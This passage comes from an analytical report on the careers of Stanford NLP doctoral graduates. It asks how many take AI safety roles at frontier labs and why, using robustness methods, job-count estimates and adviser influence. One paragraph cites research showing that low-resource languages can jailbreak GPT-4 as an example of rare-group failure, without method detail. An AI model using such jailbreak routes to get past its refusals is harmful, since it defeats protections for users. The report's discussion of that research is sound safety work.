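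Some of the people who studied robustness with Liang also went to universities. Robustness is how well a model works when its inputs differ from its training data. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists papers by Liang with Aditi Raghunathan, Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa. One of the papers with Raghunathan, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, is about how extra training can make a model worse on unfamiliar data. Koh is now an assistant professor at the University of Washington. None of the three is in the count because Liang has no public list of graduates.

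### Distributionally robust optimization

One method from this research, distributionally robust optimization, changes what a model learns to do well. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. If the data falls into groups, the average loss is

sum over all groups of (group's share of the data × loss on that group)

A model can make this number small while failing badly on a small group. Distributionally robust optimization reduces the loss on whichever group is doing worst. The table compares two models, with invented numbers for their accuracy:

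| | Common group (90% of data) | Rare group (10%) | Average | Average if the groups were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 40% | 92.2% | 69.0% |
| Model B | 91% | 88% | 90.7% | 89.5% |

Ordinary training would select Model A, and the robust method would select Model B. "Distributionally" refers to the mix of groups. The average loss can't be higher than the loss on the worst group, whatever the mix, so improving the worst group gives some protection if the model's users differ from the people in its training data.

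The sentence pairs in Bowman's datasets illustrate the problem. If most of the pairs containing "not" or "nobody" are contradictions, a program could do well on average by answering "contradiction" whenever it found a negative word. It would fail on the rare group of pairs like "The man is asleep" and "The man is not running", where the second sentence follows from the first.

To train a model to do better on its worst-performing group, developers can give each group a weight, then repeatedly raise the weights of groups with high losses and update the model on the weighted examples.

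This method has a limitation with large networks, which can memorise their training examples. Training loss is then close to zero on every group, so the method has nothing left to correct, even though the network may still fail on new examples from the rare group. Developers therefore also have to limit memorisation, for instance by stopping training early.

The method also needs someone to specify the groups. Saab worked on a related problem at Stanford in *Domino*, a project on finding systematic errors in models.

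Robustness matters for safety because a model that refuses dangerous requests 99.9% of the time on average might still fail almost every time for one kind of user. Stephen Bach, a Brown University professor on the Hazy Research list, co-wrote *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, whose title describes such a failure. The rare group here is languages with little training data. Training the model to do better on its worst language would be a sensible response, but it wouldn't help against an attacker who found a weakness outside the groups the developers had thought of.

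### Building models at frontier labs

Finn's graduates took this route most often. The IRIS Lab lists three of them at Google DeepMind, but their entries don't describe their work. The clearest cases are graduates who had other advisers.

At Google DeepMind, Saab helped lead Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, and AMIE, a system for diagnostic conversations with patients. This counts as capabilities work because its main aim is to make the models better at medicine, even though their errors could hurt people.

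Sang Michael Xie, who co-authored a paper with Koh, Sagawa and Liang at Stanford, works on training data at OpenAI, including model-written synthetic data. Choosing data is one of the less visible ways to improve a model, and robustness research applies directly to it. If the groups are books, code and web pages, the group weights indicate which type of text the model is learning worst and might need more of. It isn't publicly known whether Xie uses this method at OpenAI, but it would work just as well for a developer with no interest in rare groups of people.

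Shengjia Zhao may be the most senior Stanford-trained researcher to take this route. He moved from OpenAI to Meta and became chief scientist of its Superintelligence Labs in July 2025. He isn't counted because he isn't on any of the advisers' lists.

### Work that could still help safety

Professors could have the largest effect on safety, because each of them can train many researchers. Steinhardt at Berkeley and Hewitt at Columbia are the obvious cases. Bowman co-supervised Shi Feng as a postdoc at NYU, and Feng is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. Sharon Li, from the Hazy Research list, runs a lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that studies how to make machine learning reliable. One of her papers is about detecting false statements by language models without labelled examples. Henderson, who has a joint post at Princeton, could prepare people for AI policy,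 which needs researchers who understand the technology.

The companies could help in a smaller way. Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026) presents open models as a way to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Open models are also very useful for interpretability, because researchers need access to a model's internal signals to change them. Wu and Arora needed Google's open Gemma models for AxBench. But developers can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so any dangerous ability stays available.

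When a graduate becomes a professor, their students may still go to the same labs as everyone else's. Danqi Chen, one of Manning's graduates, lists six people who finished doctorates under her at Princeton between 2024 and 2026. By June 2026, two were at Meta and one was at OpenAI. Those three wrote theses on language models' training, memory and use of information. Only one of the six, Dan Friedman, wrote a thesis on interpretability, and Chen lists him at Apple.

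## What does the pattern say about Stanford's research culture?

Of the 86 graduates in the count, 16 work at frontier labs, and only two of those 16, Bowman and Wu, have documented safety roles. This could be because Stanford's professors don't encourage safety work, but it could also be because the labs had few safety jobs to offer, students had chosen their careers before they arrived, or advisers' contacts at companies mattered more than their opinions.

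### How many safety roles to expect by chance

Suppose a share p of a lab's researchers work on safety, and the lab assigns Stanford graduates to teams in the same proportions as everyone else. If N graduates join, about N × p of them should work on safety. For 20 graduates joining labs where one researcher in ten works on safety, the expected number is 20 × 0.1 = 2.

The real number will vary around two. The chance of exactly k safety roles is

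(ways of choosing k people from 20) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

There are 190 ways of choosing two people from 20, so the chance of exactly two safety roles is 190 × 0.01 × 0.150, or about 29%. The same sum gives the other chances:

| Safety roles among 20 graduates | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 or more | 13% |

A department with four safety roles has twice the expected number, but 13% of departments would have four or more by luck. Almost as many would have none. The chance of five or more is about 4%, which is below the usual 5% cutoff.

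The formula also assumes that graduates' jobs are independent of one another, which isn't true at Stanford. Gu and Goel founded a company together, and Tamkin's former co-authors Ganguli and Handa both worked with him again at Anthropic. Suppose the 20 graduates come in ten pairs, and both members of each pair always take the same kind of job. The expected number of safety roles is still two, but the chance of four or more doubles to 26%. Such ties alone can therefore make one department look much more interested in safety than another.

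### What share of lab researchers work on safety?

Outsiders can only estimate p. The best-known attempt is *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called the figures a "rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people those companies employ.

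Olson doesn't explain in the column how the count was made or what qualified as safety. Alignment research, policy and the removal of abusive users are different jobs, and a count of all three would be much broader than this report's definition of a safety role. The average also hides big differences between companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three.

The 3.4% is also a share of all staff, including salespeople, lawyers and accountants, and few people with machine learning doctorates apply for those jobs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in early March, while research made up 12% and 7%.

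A better estimate of p would divide the number of safety staff by the number of researchers, which nobody outside the companies knows. The table shows four possibilities for the 16 graduates at frontier labs. The last row uses Anthropic's share of job openings.

| Researchers as a share of staff | Safety share of researchers (p) | Expected safety roles among 16 graduates | Chance of two or more |
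|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 1.1 | 30% |
| 25% | 13.6% | 2.2 | 66% |
| 12% | 28.3% | 4.5 | 96% |

All four rows assume that everyone Olson counted is a researcher. Some of them probably work on policy or on removing abusive users, so each row likely overstates p. The last row is the least believable because it relies on job openings, which show where a company is growing, not whom it already employs. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement might lead to one hire, ten or none.

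Two safety roles would be a little surprising in the first row and fewer than expected in the last. Lab demand can therefore explain the Stanford figure, but only because p is so uncertain that it could explain almost any figure. The count of two is also uncertain, because public records don't name the teams of nine of the 16 graduates. The true number could in principle be anything from two to 11. People on alignment and interpretability teams also tend to publish and to describe their work on their own pages, which makes them easier to find than people improving a product.

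The labs' publications offer another way to estimate p. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a Gemini model to classify the titles of research posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as safety, capabilities or other, then estimated how each company's safety share had changed. The samples were small, with 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. They also differed in kind, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on their front pages, while Google DeepMind keeps an index of papers. The analysis treats Google DeepMind's share as the better guide to how researchers spend their time.

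Counting publications probably overstates the share of researchers who work on safety. A company gains little by publishing a method that would help its competitors build better models, but it can usually publish a paper about a safety failure, and doing so may improve its reputation.

### Differences between the labs

A single p for all the labs is misleading, because the graduates aren't spread evenly. Seven are at Google or Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Meta, which Olson didn't count. Bowman has a safety role at Anthropic, Tamkin has a mixed one, and Mu has co-written two of the company's safety papers. Of the four graduates at OpenAI, the three whose work is known all do capabilities work.

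The labs' hiring differs in the same direction. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, counted job advertisements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found the most safety openings at Anthropic. These included jobs for machine learning engineers on its Safeguards team, who build protections into its products. OpenAI had an Alignment team but wasn't publicly recruiting for it, and its "safety" openings were mostly in ordinary security. This is hard to reconcile with Mentat's figure of 200 safety staff at OpenAI, more than half of Olson's total. The job count and Mentat's figure could both be right if OpenAI had a large safety staff that wasn't growing.

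Demand also changes quickly. By July 2026, labs were trying to strengthen their safety teams as models became more powerful, and OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). A 2022 graduate and a 2026 graduate with the same interests would have had very different chances of a safety job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements (*Leading AI companies*). Researchers could use it to estimate demand in the month each person graduated, though only at those two companies.

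Even knowing the exact share of safety researchers at each lab wouldn't settle the question. If 30% of Anthropic's researchers worked on safety, we would expect about one in a group of three Stanford graduates there to do so, which matches the records. But some people choose Anthropic because they want to work on safety, so adjusting for employer would remove part of the effect being studied.

Lab demand also can't explain Steinhardt or Geiger, who work outside the frontier labs and account for half the narrow count. Someone who starts an organisation, as Steinhardt did, needs a funder but not a vacancy at a lab.

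### Openness and benchmarks

CRFM set out to open up a field that industry dominated. According to Stanford HAI's profile of Liang, he now aims to make foundation models more accessible through open source and more understandable through rigorous benchmarking. The profile lists robustness and interpretability among his past research subjects and doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

A student who shared those aims might build tests like HELM, score companies on how much they disclose, as Bommasani does, or help run open models at a company such as Together AI. None of these is a safety role as defined here, but many people who worry about AI would consider them useful, because outsiders can't check a company's claims about a model they can't examine. A low narrow count could therefore come from professors who care a lot about the dangers of AI but think the main ones are secrecy and concentrated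 power.

CRFM's founders wanted more people to be able to train large models, which conflicts with the view of people who want development to slow down. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction and spoke at Stanford that November. Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that Coxon wanted governments to allow no more than 5% of AI computing power to go to training.

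He also argued that attacking is easier than defending in biological warfare, so someone with a weaker model can still hurt someone with a stronger one. If that is right, giving everyone equal access doesn't make everyone equally safe, which counts against releasing models openly.

Supporters of open models can answer that university projects add little to the danger, because other organisations already release more capable models. Epoch AI puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack ability, and the leading open model comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. If Stanford stopped releasing models, it would barely hinder attackers, and its interpretability researchers would lose models they can look inside. But the same gap means that any dangerous ability in a closed model reaches the public about half a year later. For people on Coxon's side, that is a reason to slow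 the development of closed models as well.

Other professors' interests don't fit neatly on either side. The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford's most influential AI figures of 2025* (2026) describes Yejin Choi's work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to build the views of different groups of people into AI systems. This is close to Potts's question about whose wishes a system should follow. Carlos Guestrin, who became director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 2025, focuses on interpretability and on checking AI outputs so that people can trust them. Manning co-wrote the DPO paper and AxBench, but neither paper commits him to a view on catastrophic risk.

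The clearest faculty contribution on catastrophic risk has been to policy. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, led a June 2025 report on AI governance for the governor of California, and The Stanford Daily credits the report with shaping a state law passed that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. Much of the work on the report came from its lead author, Bommasani, a graduate who is in neither safety count.

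Research interests like Choi's and Guestrin's will take years to affect where graduates go. Choi joined Stanford HAI in January 2025. On the standard six-year schedule, a student who started with her that autumn would finish in 2031. The destinations of 2016–2026 graduates mostly reflect their advisers' interests when the students arrived, between about 2010 and 2020.

### Salaries and computing power

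Many graduates might go to the labs whatever their professors thought. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, June 2025) reported that technology companies were offering new AI PhDs high six-figure salaries and sometimes more than a million dollars. Some professors feared a "brain drain" from universities.

According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, AI researchers who leave academic jobs for good see their earnings rise by 63% compared with similar researchers who move between academic jobs. They also publish 65% fewer papers a year and file far more patents. Young researchers account for most of the recent increase in departures, and many of them go to large, long-established companies.

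The fall in publishing also weakens the evidence about Stanford's graduates. When someone's only public job title is "research scientist", their papers are often the best clue to which team they work on. If they publish a third as many after leaving a university, it could take three years instead of one to see a pattern.

Salaries help explain why people choose a lab over a university, but they explain much less about which team people join. All five frontier labs could presumably match one another's offers for a strong candidate, and they also pay safety researchers well.

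Computing power may matter more to people who want to do research. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, write that in AI, unlike most sciences, a job in industry often gives better access to the research frontier than a university post. One adviser told them that students prefer companies because companies have large computing clusters and can spend far more. A professor therefore doesn't have to see placing a student at a lab as losing the student to business, and a department that cares mostly about pure research could still send many graduates to labs.

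### Advisers' contacts

Fry and Glennon's study is the best evidence on how advisers affect their students' jobs. It uses data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to follow the careers of 1,757 people with AI doctorates from top American universities. Fry and Glennon added details about the advisers, publication records, surveys of students and advisers, and interviews. To learn how students from abroad reach the leading AI companies, they compared these students with Americans in the same programmes. More than half of the graduates had taken their first degrees outside the United States, and almost 30% came from low- and middle-income countries in Asia, mainly India and China.

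They found effects at three stages:

1. On arrival, students from abroad were more likely to have an adviser from their home country than they would be if universities assigned advisers at random. Such advisers can judge unfamiliar grades and universities, and may already know the applicants.
2. During the doctorate, students whose advisers had ties to industry did more internships and joint projects with companies. The link was stronger for students from the Asian countries, especially where the university had few formal arrangements with companies.
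3. After graduating, the Asian students were more likely than Americans to join a top AI company, and internships were a common way in. The difference remained after Fry and Glennon allowed for many other factors, and they found no clear evidence that these students were less interested in academic careers.

Some of this was also self-selection. Students from abroad said they had been more interested in industry before they started. But Fry and Glennon concluded that incentives and preferences didn't fully explain the pattern, because advisers' connections and internships mattered too.

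The study is observational, so it can't prove that an adviser's contacts caused a student to join a company. Students who want to work in industry may look for well-connected advisers. The study also doesn't separate safety jobs from others. Still, it offers a plausible explanation of why Stanford's advisers differ so much in where their students go. Ré's students have gone to companies he helped found, and Finn's students have often joined Google DeepMind. In each case the adviser's contacts could have had more influence than the adviser's beliefs about AI.

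Visas are another factor in where graduates work, but outsiders can't see it from an alumni page. The H-1B, the main work visa for skilled employees, is capped at 85,000 a year, and the government holds a lottery when applications exceed the cap. Only about 42% of entries succeeded in the 2022 fiscal year. Universities and research nonprofits are exempt from the cap. Someone who needs a visa might therefore choose a professorship over a startup, or a large company with experienced immigration lawyers over a small safety organisation.

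### Professors who leave

Several Stanford professors have themselves left for companies or taken leave to work at them. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs in July 2026, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting on professors who had joined AI companies that year. A doctoral student Koyejo supervised had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, warned that such departures would weaken the West's ability to compete in open AI.

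Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, said universities hope that professors who take leave to work in industry will learn how the best systems work, then come back and teach it to students. He expected most of his colleagues who had gone to labs on leave to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up industry's computing resources and return to supervising students who had hardly any.

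Researchers who leave for a company may still work on safety. Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI, which attacks companies' AI agents to find their weaknesses and sells software that blocks harmful behaviour while the agents run. According to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese report from June 2026, its other founders, Dawn Song and Bo Li, also moved to Meta, which wanted them to make its agents more secure. Guestrin, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, has been Virtue AI's chief scientist, so he too has a connection to security work at a frontier lab through the company. A graduate who made the same move as Koyejo would probably be counted as taking a safety role.

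The pull of the AI labs extends beyond computer science. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider that she worried about losing faculty to the labs, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, will be away from Stanford this academic year. The business school has its own research culture and trained none of the graduates counted here, so the pull is unlikely to come from anything particular to the NLP Group.

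Companies may affect academic research even when nobody leaves to join them. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told the Washington Post that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic (reposted by Jewish World Review as *AI poaching*). He thought this could restrict what researchers study and which policies they recommend. Casper has said he will never work for a large technology company.

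It isn't clear which way this pressure would push a student. A student hoping for a job at Anthropic might avoid criticising the company but choose a safety subject, because Anthropic hires for safety. The count would then include that student as a safety researcher, though the job market had influenced the choice. Someone at Stanford with strong views about the danger of AI might refuse to join a lab, and so would not appear in the lab figures.

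### Campus safety groups

Stanford has a student group, Stanford AI Alignment, and a research centre, the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Either could have interested students in the subject, but the available evidence suggests that the four people in the narrow count came to it in other ways. Bowman's interest in safety seems to date from his time at NYU. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with researchers at Google and OpenAI in 2016, two years before he graduated. Wu and Geiger worked on interpretability with Potts and Icard. But people seldom mention a student reading group on a professional page, so any of the four could have had some contact with either organisation.

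By autumn 2026 the subject had reached a much larger audience on campus. Grayson reported that about 200 people filled a room at Stanford HAI to hear Coxon talk with Rob Reich, a political scientist who advises California's governor on AI. Coxon accused the labs of talking about slowing down only to keep their employees from leaving. Mehran Sahami, who chairs the computer science department, asked whether labs could measure the unemployment a model would cause before releasing it. Coxon said this was hard and recommended releasing models gradually.

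Reich also asked what careers students should choose. Coxon replied that technically minded students had about a year left to contribute at frontier labs before AI systems took over the work of improving themselves. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us". One of the labs' best-known critics didn't tell Stanford students to stay away from them. The frontier lab total would include any student who took his advice, but it wouldn't show that a warning about extinction was the reason.

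There was opposition too. Justin Wang's (2026) investigation for the campus newspaper The Stanford Review, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, argued that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a slowdown. It focused on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of American frontier labs had signed on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and the article linked both to effective altruism through their leaders' earlier jobs, political donations and funders.

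The links seem real, but they are weaker evidence than the headline suggests. People who share a concern often work for the same organisations and apply to the same foundations, whether or not anyone is directing them. Organising an open letter is ordinary political activity, and the article doesn't explain why 1,300 employees with well-paid jobs would sign something they didn't believe.

The letter is also a reason not to infer researchers' views on AI from their job titles. More than three times as many employees signed it as Olson counted in safety jobs, so most signatories must work on something else, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same companies. Some of the Stanford graduates who do capabilities work may be just as worried about AI as those on alignment teams.

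### One foundation's role

The critics' interest in funding is relevant to Stanford. Six of the graduates in the count have a safety or mixed role, and a seventh, Mu, probably does. At least four of the seven (Mu, Tamkin, Steinhardt and Bowman) have had a fellowship, a post or research funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

The connections could mean that an outside foundation did more than Stanford to move the university's graduates towards safety. A fellowship pays a student's costs, introduces them to other fellows and makes them less dependent on an adviser's grants. It could free them to spend a year on a problem their adviser wouldn't have chosen.

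But foundations also look for people who are already interested. Steinhardt had written about safety before he went to Open Philanthropy, and Bowman described the foundation's support for his group after he had changed direction. For Mu and Tamkin, it isn't clear from public records whether the interest or the contact with the foundation came first. Four people is also a very small sample, and anyone who has worked on alignment is more likely to have dealt with one of the field's largest funders.

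### Why destinations can't separate these explanations

Three things have to happen before a graduate takes a safety job. Some students arrive already wanting one, and others come to want one during the doctorate. An employer then has to hire them. Alumni lists record only the result. Here are three invented departments, each with 100 graduates:

| | Department A | Department B | Department C |
|---|---|---|---|
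| Wanted safety work on arrival | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Wanted it on graduating | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Got a safety job | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Three hypothetical departments with different research cultures could have the same alumni list. Department A's strong culture of safety changed the minds of 15 students, but only half of those who wanted safety jobs found one. Department B changed nobody's mind but attracted applicants who were already interested in safety. Department C had a small influence, and employers hired everyone who wanted safety work.

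Employers' hiring choices also affect the pattern. Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview, and Axios (2026) reports that it includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. If the interview works, Anthropic's staff will care more about safety than its applicants do on average. The company would then have chosen its Stanford graduates partly for their values, so those values would be poor evidence of what Stanford taught them.

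Differences between advisers look more promising because students of the same university share its location and reputation, but students choose their advisers. Those already interested in interpretability will tend to choose Potts over Finn, and those who like robots will tend to choose Finn, so the two advisers' alumni lists would differ even if neither had influenced a student's career. All of Finn's graduates also finished after 2019, when there were more jobs at labs, while some of Jurafsky's finished before Anthropic existed.

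Researchers could learn more by asking students about their plans in the first year and again at graduation. Fry and Glennon did part of this in their surveys by asking about goals before the doctorate, but a question about safety would have to be more specific than one about industry. Researchers could also compare students who chose Stanford over, say, Berkeley with students who had the same two offers and chose Berkeley. The two groups would have been similar at the start, so a later difference would be better evidence of each university's effect, provided interest in safety hadn't decided which offer they took.

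A record of the jobs people turned down would also help, because it would show which graduates chose an alignment team over a better-paid job on a product team and which took the only offer they had. Graduates rarely publish this, and advisers have no reason to include it on their alumni pages.
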